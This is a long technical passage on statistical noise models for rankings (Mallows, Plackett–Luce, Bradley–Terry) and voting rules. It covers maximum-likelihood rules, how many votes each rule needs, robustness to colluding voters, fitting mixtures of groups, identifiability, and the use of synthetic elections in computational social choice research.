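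These noise models reveal a rule's assumptions. In the model for Borda's rule with three alternatives, a voter ranks the best one first, second or third with odds of 4 : 2 : 1. This is a generalised Mallows model by alternative, with a φ of 0.5 for the best alternative and 1 for the others. For plurality the odds are 2 : 1 : 1, so voters who don't put the best alternative first are as likely to put it last as second, which is implausible if they are trying to judge quality.

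Some rules have no such noise model, which can be shown by merging two profiles. Suppose a rule always returns the outcome that makes the votes most probable, and that it returns s for each of two separate groups of voters. If votes are independent, the probability of the merged profile under any outcome is the product of the two groups' probabilities under that outcome. Since s maximizes both factors, it also maximizes the product, so the rule must return s for the merged profile. A rule that returns s for both groups but not for the merged profile therefore has no noise model with independent votes under which it always returns the most likely outcome.

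STV fails when the task is to find a winner:

| Ballot | First group | Second group |
|---|---:|---:|
| A B C | 4 | 0 |
| A C B | 0 | 4 |
| B A C | 6 | 3 |
| C A B | 3 | 6 |

In the first group, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B 7 to 6. In the second group, B drops out and A beats C 7 to 6. But when the groups are merged, A has only 8 first places, while B and C have 9 each, so A drops out first.

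STV passes the test for whole rankings, because if both groups produce the same complete order of elimination, so does the merged profile. Conitzer and Sandholm found a noise model for STV rankings, but it requires some errors to be so much rarer than others that the first elimination outweighs all later ones. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, later showed that this works only up to a fixed number of votes, and that no noise model gives STV when the number of votes is unlimited.

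Four other rules fail for both winners and rankings:

- **Bucklin** counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until an alternative has a majority.
- **Copeland** counts each alternative's head-to-head wins minus its losses.
- **Maximin** looks at each alternative's worst head-to-head result.
- **Ranked pairs** accepts the head-to-head results in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle.

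Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia also showed that a rule that treats all alternatives alike returns the maximum-likelihood ranking under some noise model if and only if each ballot gives points to every possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. The logarithms of a noise model's probabilities can serve as the points, and a rule's points give a noise model in which each ballot's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of the points. The Kemeny rule, for example, gives a ranking one point for every pair of alternatives that the ranking and the ballot put in the same order.

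The result is stricter for rules that choose winners. Among those that treat alternatives alike and meet a mild continuity condition, only scoring rules can qualify. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) derives this by combining a theorem that Young proved in 1975 with the finding in *Common Voting Rules* that no rule failing the merging test can qualify.

Having a noise model is only a weak argument for a rule, since the model may be as implausible as the one for plurality. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that without the independence requirement, every rule would have a noise model, because we could invent one in which voters never jointly produce a profile that leads the rule to a wrong answer.

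### How many votes do different rules need?

A more practical way to judge a rule is by how many votes it needs to find the true ranking with, say, 95% probability. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) prove that no rule needs fewer votes from a Mallows model than the Kemeny rule with random tie-breaking, whatever the number of alternatives and the required probability. The Kemeny rule picks the most likely ranking under this model, but that alone doesn't guarantee the result, since they also construct a noise model in which another rule needs fewer votes than the one that picks the most likely ranking.

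Many other rules do nearly as well. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule pairwise-majority consistent if, whenever the head-to-head majorities form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs all have this property. For all such rules, the required number of votes grows only with the logarithm of m.

Neighbours in the central order have the smallest expected majority. On average, the better one gets a share 1/(1 + φ) of the votes. This share doesn't depend on m, and the chance that a majority goes the wrong way falls exponentially with the number of votes. More alternatives mean more pairs that could go wrong, but a modest number of extra votes makes up for this. With φ = 0.5, about 55 votes give a 95% chance that every majority is correct among ten alternatives, and about 93 votes are enough for a hundred. Noise matters much more, since ten alternatives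 need about 2,300 votes when φ = 0.9.

Under any rule, the number of votes needed to recover the true ranking reliably grows at least logarithmically with the number of alternatives, m. There are m − 1 rankings that differ from the truth only by a swap of two neighbours, and any set of n votes is at least φⁿ times as probable under each of them as under the truth. Unless n grows with log m, these rankings are collectively too likely for any rule to recover the truth reliably.

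Copeland and ranked pairs therefore recover the true ranking at the best possible rate under Mallows noise, even though neither is a maximum likelihood estimator for any independent noise model. The profiles that show their inconsistency contain majority cycles, which become rare as the number of Mallows votes grows.

Plurality does far worse because it counts only first places. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, one of the two worst alternatives comes first on about one ballot in 341. With twenty alternatives, this falls to about one in 350,000. Until one of the two appears in first place, plurality cannot order them. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of votes plurality needs grows at least as fast as (1/φ)^m.

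This failure is only in ranking the bottom alternatives. In the same example, the best alternative gets half of the first places and the second best gets a quarter, so a moderate number of votes is enough to identify the winner.

Borda's rule uses every rank, and the proven upper bound on the number of votes it needs is proportional to m² log m, which grows faster than logarithmically but far more slowly than exponentially. With approval ballots, on which voters mark their favourites without ordering them, the number of votes needed depends on how many alternatives each voter marks. Caragiannis and Micha show in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* that this number is polynomial in m if each voter approves a random number of alternatives. Varying the number approved helps because a fixed cut-off gives little information about the order of alternatives far above or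 below it.

### Do real errors follow Mallows?

All these numbers assume Mallows noise, but experiments on tasks with known answers provide direct evidence against that assumption. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them, and pictures by the number of dots they contained. They combined the answers with several voting rules and compared the results with the true orders. The votes differed from the predictions of popular theoretical models. In a follow-up to their own work, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah cite these experiments to support the view that real noise can take unpredictable forms.

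The potato test points the same way, since swap distance did worst there when people judged the weights by eye.

One reply is to look for rules that work under many kinds of noise. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, given enough votes, every pairwise-majority consistent rule recovers the true ranking whenever a ranking's probability falls, at whatever rate, as its swap distance from the truth grows. The same holds when distance is measured by the footrule or by the largest number of places that any alternative moves. These rules also recover the true ranking under Plackett–Luce noise, because the alternative with the greater weight wins each pair more than half the time.

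With enough votes, the choice among the better rules may not matter. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* cites a condition under which Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all agree. The condition is that if a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the larger of the two. Mallows and Plackett–Luce both satisfy it.

These guarantees don't depend on the model's exact formula, but they all require more people to be right than wrong about each pair. When voters judge which of two pictures has more dots, for example, most may choose the wrong one if spread-out dots look more numerous. Adding votes then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Voters who copy each other cause a similar problem, because their errors no longer cancel out.

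### What if some votes are corrupt?

Majorities between neighbours in the true order can be narrow, so a small group of colluding voters can reverse many of them. Suppose φ = 0.9 and just over 5% of voters all report the true order with the first and second alternatives exchanged, the third and fourth exchanged, and so on. Honest voters prefer the better of two neighbours by only 52.6% to 47.4%, so with many voters the colluders reverse the majority in every exchanged pair. Every pairwise-majority consistent rule, including Kemeny, then returns the colluders' order, which with 100 alternatives has 50 pairs in the wrong order.

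Liu and Moitra designed an estimator that limits this kind of damage. They assume that the honest votes come from a Mallows model and that an adversary, after seeing all of them, replaces a fixed share with arbitrary rankings. They measure the error as the square root of the sum of squared displacements, which would be 10 in the example above and about 3.2 with ten alternatives. Their estimator's error depends on the share of corrupt votes but doesn't grow with the number of alternatives. No method can improve on this error by more than logarithmic factors.

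The estimator works by filtering votes. Honest Mallows voters who reverse one pair of neighbours are not much more likely to reverse another pair far away in the ranking, whereas the colluders reverse all their pairs together. The colluders therefore produce more variation in one direction than the model allows, and the filter can remove their votes. Working out how much variation is normal requires knowing the central order, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the two, using each estimate to improve the other.

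The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that with three or more possible winners, every rule except a dictatorship gives some voter an incentive to lie in some situation. Liu and Moitra don't remove that incentive, but they limit how far a coalition of strategic voters can move the result. Their guarantee depends on honest voters following a single Mallows model. If they don't, a sincere minority with unusual opinions could look just like a group of colluders.

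### What if the truth contains a cycle?

Alternatives can also differ in several ways at once, so that A is truly better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Elkind and Shah allow for this by modifying Condorcet's model so that one alternative in each pair is truly better, but these comparisons need not form a ranking. Voters judge each pair correctly with the same probability and report their judgments even if they form a cycle, instead of starting again.

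An alternative is best if it truly beats all the others. Write M(A, B) for the number of voters who prefer A to B minus the number who prefer B to A. If every pattern of pairwise facts is equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is best is

1 / (1 + φ^M(A, B)) × 1 / (1 + φ^M(A, C)) × ⋯,

with one factor for each rival. This is quick to compute, whereas finding the alternative most likely to be best in the ranking model is NP-hard. When φ is close enough to 1, the answer is again a Borda winner. When φ is close enough to 0, it is an alternative with the smallest total margin of defeat, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed. Elkind and Shah also suggest returning every alternative that is the most likely winner for some φ, and in their simulations this usually leaves very few.

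On Condorcet's 60 votes with φ = 0.5, the formula gives B a probability of 1.5% and A about 0.1%. B is the most likely winner, as under the Kemeny rule, but the model also gives a probability of 98% to the cycle, in which case no alternative is best. The rule picks B only because it must return a winner. How much confidence the winner deserves therefore depends heavily on whether cycles in the votes reflect error or a true cycle. The votes alone cannot settle this, because the ranking model excludes true cycles by assumption.

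### What if there is no true ranking?

In many elections voters disagree because they want different things. The psychologists who voted in the APA election were not trying to estimate the correct order of the five candidates, and neither were the people who ranked sushi. In such elections there is no reason to regard the Kemeny ranking as true, but there are other reasons to use it.

Kemeny treated the votes as data and looked for a ranking that represents them well. His rule gives the median of the votes, the ranking with the smallest sum of distances to them. The mean instead minimises the sum of squared distances. Young (1994) prefers the median and gives an example with 41 voters: 21 report A B C, 5 report B C A, 4 report C A B and 11 report C B A. The median is A B C, which a majority reported. The mean is B A C, because squaring gives extra weight to the voters furthest from the majority.

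*Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, compares the search for a true ranking with the search for the nearest consensus. The Kemeny rule does both using the same distance. According to Caragiannis and colleagues, it is the only common rule examined in that paper that does so.

Young also argues for the Kemeny rule from axioms. It is the only ranking rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, respects unanimous preferences, passes the merging test, and satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last condition means that the order within any consecutive block of the result stays the same when the alternatives outside the block are removed. In Young's example with 100 voters, adding three weaker alternatives changes Borda's ranking of the three serious ones from B A C to C A B. The Kemeny rule ranks them A B C in both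 cases.

These arguments support the Kemeny rule as a compromise, but a median ranking can disregard a large minority. If 51% of voters report one ranking and 49% report its exact reversal, the Kemeny rule returns the majority's ranking and overrides the minority on every pair of alternatives. Such a profile would be extraordinarily unlikely if voters were reporting a true ranking with independent errors, given a large electorate and more than a few alternatives. If voters' tastes differ, it only requires two opposed camps. Collecting more votes would then measure the camps' sizes more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the result closer to a ranking both could accept.

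## How are these models fitted, and what if voters form several groups?

Fitting a Mallows model means choosing a central order and a value of φ. If the swap distances from n votes to a central order add up to D, the log-likelihood of the votes is

D × ln φ − n × ln Z.

The first step is to find the Kemeny ranking, which minimizes D, or to approximate it if an exact search isn't feasible. The second step is to choose φ. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to ln φ is D minus n times the model's expected swap distance, so the best φ makes the expected distance equal the observed average, D/n. Only one value of φ does this, because the expected distance rises with φ.

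Suppose ten people vote as follows:

| Ballot | Votes | Distance from A B C | Votes expected after fitting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A B C | 5 | 0 | 4.8 |
| A C B | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B A C | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B C A | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C A B | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C B A | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |

The distances from A B C add up to 7, compared with 11 for the next best order, A C B, so A B C is the central order. The average distance from it is 0.7. With three alternatives, the expected distance is 0.58 at φ = 0.3 and 0.90 at φ = 0.5. It reaches 0.70 at φ = 0.37, so the estimate of φ is 0.37.

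This estimate is probably a little low. The Kemeny ranking is always at least as close to the votes as the true central order is, so the observed average distance tends to understate the spread. With a single vote, the Kemeny ranking is that vote and the fitted φ is 0. Alimohammadi and Asgari cite an analysis by Tang that points to the same bias.

### How many votes are enough?

The number of votes needed to find the central order grows with log m, where m is the number of alternatives. Once that order is known, the spread parameter φ becomes easier to estimate as m grows. Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* that estimating φ to within ε then takes a number of votes proportional to 1/(mε²).

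This follows from repeated insertion. Each alternative after the first makes some number of jumps, and the swap distance is the sum of these numbers. They are independent, and their distributions all depend on the same φ, so one ranking of 100 alternatives gives 99 observations for estimating φ. If the central order is known and φ is 0.5, the standard error of an estimate from a single ranking is about 0.15 with ten alternatives, 0.036 with a hundred and 0.011 with a thousand.

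In most elections the central order is not known in advance, and finding it takes far more than one vote. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give a bound for this step proportional to log(m)/γ, where φ is at most 1 − γ, but the power of γ must be wrong. With two alternatives, finding the central order is like deciding which side of a coin is more likely to land up. When φ is close to 1, the coin's bias is about γ/4, and detecting it takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/γ². The figures given earlier for ten alternatives fit 1/γ² much better than 1/γ, since γ shrinks by a factor of five when φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, while the votes needed rise from 55 to about 2,300.

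More alternatives don't make the whole distribution easier to learn. To estimate the probability of every set of rankings to within ε, we need on the order of 1/ε² + log m votes, where m is the number of alternatives. The estimate of φ improves with m, but a given error in φ also distorts a long ranking more than a short one, and the two effects cancel.

The same paper covers models in which blocks of alternatives share a φ. If there are d blocks and the smallest contains b alternatives, the number of votes needed to estimate all the φs is proportional to d/(bε²), apart from logarithmic factors. Each vote contains many observations of a large block's φ. In generalised Mallows by alternative, each block has one member, so each added alternative brings a new parameter but no extra information about the existing ones. These results assume that the analyst knows which alternatives are in each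 block.

### Fitting Plackett–Luce

A Plackett–Luce voter who ranks m alternatives makes m − 1 choices, since the last place needs none. The log-likelihood is a sum over all these choices of

ln(weight of the alternative chosen) − ln(total weight of the alternatives still available).

The best weights have to be found iteratively, because no formula gives them directly. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) extends a method that Zermelo published for paired comparisons in 1929. Each round multiplies every alternative's weight by the number of times voters chose it, divided by the number of times they would be expected to choose it under the current weights.

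In the ten ballots above, voters chose A nine times, B seven times and C four times. Equal weights predict 4.83 choices of A, 7.33 of B and 7.83 of C, so the first round multiplies A's weight by 1.86 and roughly halves C's. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, the rounds give:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
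| 3 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Limit | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.12 |

At the limit, the predicted number of choices equals the actual number for every alternative. The weights differ slightly from the first-place shares of 70%, 20% and 10% because second choices count too.

The logarithms of sums make the likelihood hard to maximize because they tie all the weights together. Hunter replaces each logarithm with its tangent line at the current weights. The new function equals the log-likelihood at the current weights and lies below it everywhere else. It can be maximized separately for each weight, and moving to its maximum never lowers the true likelihood.

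The Plackett–Luce log-likelihood is concave in the utilities u = ln w, so steady improvement cannot lead to a poor local peak. It can still lack a unique maximum in two situations. If the alternatives split into two groups and no ranking includes members of both, the votes contain no information about the groups' relative strength, and many sets of weights fit equally well. If every comparison between two groups favors the same group, the likelihood keeps rising as that group's weights grow, so no finite weights are best. Ford's 1957 condition excludes both cases by requiring that, however we divide the alternatives into two groups, some member of each group ranks above some member of the other at least once. Hunter proves that, under this condition, his algorithm converges to the unique maximum from any starting point.

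The condition fails surprisingly often. Hunter's example is the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, with 87 drivers and 36 races. Four drivers finished last in every race they entered, so he had to remove them. On the other 83, the algorithm converged in 26 rounds and about 220,000 arithmetic operations, while a modified Newton–Raphson method needed over 14 million. Instead of removing drivers, one can add a prior distribution or a penalty that keeps the weights finite.

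The racing results also show how Plackett–Luce weighs different ranks. Tony Stewart had a better average place than Rusty Wallace, 12.6 against 13.2, but Wallace has the higher estimated strength. Both men entered all 36 races, so the strength of their opponents, which Hunter suggests heavily influences the estimates, can't explain this. More likely, the model penalises very low places heavily. In a race of 43 equally strong drivers, the expected number of times a driver has been chosen is 0.7 by 22nd place and 3.35 by last place. The driver in 22nd place has actually been chosen once, which is 0.3 above expectation, while the last driver has never been chosen, which is 3.35 below it. The winner is 0.98 above. The fall from 22nd to last therefore counts more than five times as much as the fall from first to 22nd. Voters who fill the bottom of their ballots carelessly can distort the estimates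 in the same way, and fitting only their top few choices avoids this.

*Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) shows that the speed of Hunter's method depends on how well the comparisons connect the alternatives, so it can be slow when few comparisons link one set of alternatives to another. Spectral methods instead use a random walk that moves from alternative i to alternative j at a rate proportional to how often j beats i. Over a long run, the walk spends time at each alternative in proportion to its weight. According to *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), one pass of such a method comes close to the maximum likelihood weights, and repeating it reaches them.

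The comparisons need not cover every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that all the estimated utilities become accurate as m grows if the pairs compared are chosen at random and their share of all pairs is at least of the order of log(m)/m. For 1,000 alternatives, that is a few thousand of the 499,500 pairs, ignoring constant factors. With far fewer random comparisons, some alternatives would usually be unconnected to the rest.

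### When voters compare only some alternatives

Plackett–Luce can be fitted to incomplete ballots with little difficulty if each one ranks a few favourites or orders a subset of the candidates. If a ballot ranks only the voter's top three, its likelihood is the product of the first three choice probabilities. If it orders a subset, Luce's axiom allows the same formula, with the denominators summing only over candidates in that subset.

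Under the Mallows model, the probability of a vote that leaves some pairs unordered is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that agree with it. This sum has a short formula when the voter sorts the alternatives into tiers without ordering those within a tier, as in star ratings or ballots that rank only a few top choices. Lu and Boutilier show that for arbitrary comparisons, such as "A over D and F over B", computing the sum is as hard as counting all the rankings that agree with them, for which no efficient method is known.

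They therefore draw rankings at random from those that agree with the vote. Their sampler adapts repeated insertion:

1. Add every comparison that follows from the stated ones. If the voter prefers A to B and B to C, add A over C.
2. Insert the alternatives in the central order, allowing only ranks that agree with the voter's comparisons. These ranks always form an unbroken block.
3. Choose among the allowed ranks with the usual odds, so that each is φ times as probable as the one below it.

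For tiered votes, this produces rankings with exactly the right probabilities. In other cases it is an approximation. In a small example from the paper, the central order is A B C and the voter has said only that A is better than C. With φ = 0.5, the sampler returns A B C with probability 0.44, A C B with 0.22 and B A C with 0.33. Lu and Boutilier present the example as exact, but the correct probabilities are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The sampler puts B above A too often because it positions B without accounting for C, which has two possible places below A if B is second but only one if B is first.

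The error can be large. Suppose a voter has ranked all but one of ten alternatives, φ is 1, and the missing alternative is the first to be inserted. That alternative should be equally likely to take any rank, but the sampler puts it in first place half the time. On randomly generated votes, however, the average divergence from the correct distribution was only 1% to 5% of that distribution's entropy. Lu and Boutilier also give an exact version, which treats each sampled ranking as a proposal and accepts or rejects it, but they found the simple sampler good enough for their experiments.

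A more serious weakness is the assumption that comparisons are missing at random. Film viewers mostly rate films they chose to watch, and voters may leave out the candidates they know least about. Lu and Boutilier acknowledge that the assumption is not always realistic.

Sørensen and colleagues take a Bayesian approach, now available in the BayesMallows software. Their prior makes every central order equally likely and large errors by individual voters improbable. The Markov chain described earlier samples the spread along with the central order, and the orders it visits show how much uncertainty remains. When votes are incomplete, the chain also samples the missing parts of each ranking.

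With very little data, the method can be unreliable. In *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)*, Hao and Austerweil (2025) wanted to combine two to four partial orders into one for patients with more than one brain disease. Each partial order gave the typical sequence in which signs of one disease appear. In preliminary experiments, repeated BayesMallows runs on the same partial orders gave very different central orders. Agreement between runs was about 0.1, where 1 means identical results, compared with over 0.9 for a Bradley–Terry fit. Hao and Austerweil therefore took the central order from Bradley–Terry and set the spread by hand.

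With only two to four partial orders, many central orders are almost equally plausible, so a method that picks one of them may well give unstable results. But fully converged runs should agree on how plausible each order is, so part of the disagreement may come from chains that were too short or from how they were summarised. Bradley–Terry is stable, but its answer isn't necessarily right, because with so few orders Ford's condition can easily fail, for example when one sign comes first in every order that includes it.

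### Opposed camps

A single Mallows or Plackett–Luce model can fail badly even with unlimited complete ballots. Suppose half the voters report A B C and the other half C B A. Every ranking is at an average distance of 1.5 from the votes, the same as under impartial culture. The best Mallows fit therefore has φ = 1 and gives each ranking a probability of one sixth, although four of the six never occur. The best Plackett–Luce fit gives A and C equal weights and B a weight √2 times as large, so B is the most likely first choice, with a probability of 41%, although no voter puts B first.

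A mixture describes such an electorate by giving each group its own model. If group g contains a share s_g of the voters and gives ranking r the probability P_g(r), then

P(r) = s₁P₁(r) + s₂P₂(r) + ⋯.

Nobody knows which group a voter belongs to, so the usual fitting method, expectation maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current models to find the probability that each voter belongs to each group. This is proportional to s_g × P_g(r).
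2. Refit each group's model, counting every voter in proportion to that probability, and set each group's share to its average probability over all voters.

For example, take two equal groups with central orders A B C and C B A, both with φ = 0.5. A voter who reports A B C belongs to the first group with probability 8/9. The ranking B A C is one swap from the first central order and two from the second, so a voter who reports it belongs to the first group with probability 2/3. When the program refits the first group, it counts these voters as 8/9 and 2/3 of a vote.

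Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum, since the likelihood of a mixture generally has several. Lu and Boutilier start from a rough clustering of the votes, run the method ten or twenty times and keep the best result. For incomplete votes, their program samples a group and a full ranking for each voter. It then improves each group's central order by swapping adjacent alternatives whenever most of the group's sampled rankings have them in the opposite order.

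They fitted the sushi survey with 3,500 rankings and used the rest to choose the number of groups. Six groups gave a good fit:

| Share | φ | Top three | Place of sea urchin | Place of salmon roe |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 17% | 0.66 | Fatty tuna, salmon roe, tuna | 10 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.74 | Shrimp, sea eel, squid | 10 | 9 |
| 17% | 0.61 | Sea urchin, fatty tuna, sea eel | 1 | 4 |
| 18% | 0.64 | Fatty tuna, tuna, shrimp | 10 | 9 |
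| 16% | 0.61 | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, tuna | 2 | 4 |
| 18% | 0.62 | Fatty tuna, sea urchin, salmon roe | 2 | 3 |

The mixture shows the division over sea urchin, which a single centre does not show. Three of the six groups, containing half the respondents, rank it last, and the other three rank it first or second. People who like sea urchin also tend to like salmon roe, except in the first group.

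The average negative log-likelihood on held-back rankings falls from roughly 14.4 with one group to 13.6 with twenty. Seshadri and colleagues split the data differently, but the best mixtures come close to the 13.47 they reported for their contextual model, and even a single group does far better than the 22.23 they reported for their Mallows fit.

The mixture is less impressive at predicting individual choices. Lu and Boutilier hid some or all of each respondent's pairwise preferences and measured the average probability the model gave to the wrong answer, which would be 0.5 for guessing. With no preferences revealed, the average was 0.43. It fell to 0.35 with 42% of the pairs revealed, but rose to 0.44 with over 90% revealed, because the pairs still hidden were mostly neighbours in the respondent's ranking, which are the hardest to predict.

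Groups are harder to interpret when there are many alternatives. When models were fitted to nearly 6,000 people's ratings of 200 films, those with five and ten groups did best on held-out data. In the five-group model, every φ was 0.97 or 0.98, and *The Shawshank Redemption* and *The Usual Suspects* were in the top twenty of all five groups. The groups are less diffuse than those values suggest, because the spread implied by a given φ depends on the number of alternatives. With 200 alternatives and φ = 0.98, the expected swap distance is about 60% of its value under impartial culture, compared with 46% for a sushi group with φ = 0.62. Lu and Boutilier describe one group as preferring older films and another as preferring quirky ones, but they base these descriptions on films that few groups share, which exaggerates the differences.

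### Can the votes identify the groups?

A mixture can fit well even if its groups are not the real ones, because different sets of groups can produce exactly the same distribution of votes. Suppose all voters are indifferent between B and C and follow Plackett–Luce models. In one electorate, half the voters put A first with probability 20% and half with probability 80%. In another, 33% of voters put A first with probability 10% and 67% with probability 69%. Up to rounding, both electorates put A first on 50% of ballots, second on 22% and third on 28%, and order B and C at random, so no number of ballots could distinguish them.

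Zhao, Piech and Xia proved in 2016, as Fang and colleagues report, that a Plackett–Luce mixture with at least (m + 1)/2 groups is not identifiable from complete rankings. The threshold is three groups for the APA's five candidates and six for ten kinds of sushi. If groups differ only in how much they like A, as in the example, the distribution depends only on A's chances of taking each rank, which are m − 1 free numbers. But G groups have 2G − 1 parameters, a weight for A in each group and G − 1 shares. Once G reaches the threshold, 2G − 1 exceeds m − 1, so different parameter values must give the same distribution.

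The same work also shows, however, that with m ≥ 6 alternatives, almost all mixtures of at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! groups are identifiable. For ten alternatives, this allows up to 24 groups. Both results hold because the exceptions, such as groups that are indifferent among all alternatives but one, require exact relationships among the weights. Real groups will rarely satisfy these exactly, but if they come close, telling the possible explanations apart may take a very large number of votes.

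Paired comparisons are less informative than full rankings if each comes from a different voter, because they reveal only the overall majority for each pair. Zhao and Xia showed in 2019 that Bradley–Terry mixtures are not always identifiable. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2022 that almost all two-group mixtures are identifiable if there are at least five alternatives and the data cover every pair. Comparing the number of parameters with the number of pairs suggests why five is the minimum. With m alternatives, a two-group mixture has 2(m − 1) + 1 parameters, so four alternatives give 7 parameters but only 6 pairs, while five give 9 parameters and 10 pairs. Fang and colleagues note that many other cases remain open.

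Some algorithms for fitting Mallows mixtures have guarantees that EM lacks. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Awasthi and colleagues, 2014) gave the first such algorithm for two groups, which recovers both central orders and estimates the other parameters in polynomial time. *Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended the result to any fixed number of groups. These guarantees require far more votes than fitting a single model does. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe the number as a high-degree polynomial in m and 1/ε, compared with log m + 1/ε² for one group. The algorithms therefore show that the problem is solvable in principle, but EM remains the practical choice.

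Adding groups to a Mallows model requires relatively few parameters. Six groups need six central orders, six φs and five free shares, while six Plackett–Luce groups of ten alternatives need 59 free numbers. The greater difficulty is interpreting the groups. If tastes vary gradually across the population, a mixture will still divide voters into groups, and a larger survey will usually support more of them. An estimator by Lebanon and Mao, which Lu and Boutilier extend to arbitrary comparisons, is the extreme case, with a small Mallows distribution centred on every observed ranking. It has as many groups as voters, so it can fit almost any pattern in the votes, but its groups no longer correspond to camps in the electorate.

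## How well do Mallows samples stand in for real elections?

Researchers often use the Mallows model without fitting it to any votes. They draw artificial ballots from it and run a voting rule or an algorithm on them. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, measured how common this is. They searched the papers of three large AI conferences (AAAI, IJCAI and AAMAS), mostly from 2010 to 2023, and found 163 with experiments on elections. Of these, 130 used ranked ballots. A paper can use several sources of votes, so the shares overlap:

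| Source of votes | Share of the 130 papers |
|---|---:|
| Impartial culture | 54.6% |
| Mallows model | 28.5% |
| Spatial models | 20% |
| Urn model | 15.3% |

Impartial culture has no parameters, so every experiment that uses it draws from the same distribution. This makes it a convenient benchmark, and Boehmer and colleagues largely accept that use. But 16.2% of the papers, about 21, relied on it alone, although hardly anyone believes that real voters agree only by chance. Impartial culture is even more common in studies where a few judges rank many alternatives to find the correct order. Those studies rarely use Mallows, even though it describes noise around a true ranking.

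### Urn and spatial models

In the urn model, voters copy each other. The urn starts with one slip for each of the m! rankings. Each voter draws a slip, reports the ranking on it, and returns it with α × m! extra copies, where α is the contagion parameter. At α = 0, the model is the same as impartial culture. At α = 0.2, the second voter copies the first about one time in six, and 100 voters produce about 16 different rankings if there are many alternatives. Urn profiles therefore contain clusters of identical ballots, whereas Mallows voters seldom match exactly unless φ is small.

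Spatial (or Euclidean) models place voters and candidates at random points, usually in a square or a cube. Each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. Chamberlin and Cohen's experiments used such models. The number of dimensions strongly affects how many rankings can occur. On a line, a voter's preference between two candidates changes only at the midpoint between them. Ten candidates have 45 midpoints, so at most 46 of the 3.6 million rankings can occur.

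Using several models can help explain a result. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) compares impartial culture with spatial models and real elections to distinguish the effects of randomness from those of ideology or actual voting behaviour.

### Why a fixed φ misleads

Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy show in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* that the structure of the votes changes with the number of alternatives when φ is fixed. At φ = 0.5, the expected swap distance from the central order is 7.3 for ten alternatives and 97.3 for a hundred, compared with 22.5 and 2,475 under impartial culture. As a share of the impartial-culture value, the distance falls from 0.32 to 0.04, so voters with a hundred alternatives are close to unanimous. Experimenters who vary the number of alternatives usually keep φ fixed, apparently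 assuming that this preserves the structure of the votes.

Repeated insertion explains the fall, because for a fixed φ below 1 the expected number of jumps grows at most in proportion to m, while the number of pairs grows with m².

The remedy is to set the share directly. The normalised dispersion, which the literature writes as norm-φ, is the expected swap distance divided by its value under impartial culture, m(m − 1)/4. Like φ, it runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for impartial culture. The table shows how the two scales drift apart:

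| Alternatives | Normalised dispersion at φ = 0.5 | Normalised dispersion at φ = 0.9 | φ that gives a normalised dispersion of 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

No simple formula is known for converting a normalised dispersion to φ. But the dispersion always rises with φ, so a program can find φ by binary search. With ten alternatives and a target of 0.5, it might first try φ = 0.5, which gives a dispersion of 0.32, too low. It then tries 0.75, which gives 0.63, too high, then 0.625, which gives 0.46, and soon settles at 0.65. It then samples rankings by repeated insertion as usual.

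With five alternatives, φ and the normalised dispersion are nearly equal. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) generates five-candidate elections at φ = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which correspond to normalised dispersions of 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, so normalising would have barely changed them.

Drawing φ at random also causes trouble when there are many alternatives. If an experimenter picks φ uniformly between 0 and 1 for elections with 100 candidates, about 95% of the elections will be closer to agreement than to disorder. Even researchers who later argued for normalisation had made a similar choice. Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, the survey's online database, lists ten values of φ for *Drawing a Map of Elections in the Space of Statistical Cultures*, ranging from 0.001 to 0.999, all for 100 candidates. The seven values that are 0.75 or less all give normalised dispersions below 0.12.

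### What each version keeps constant

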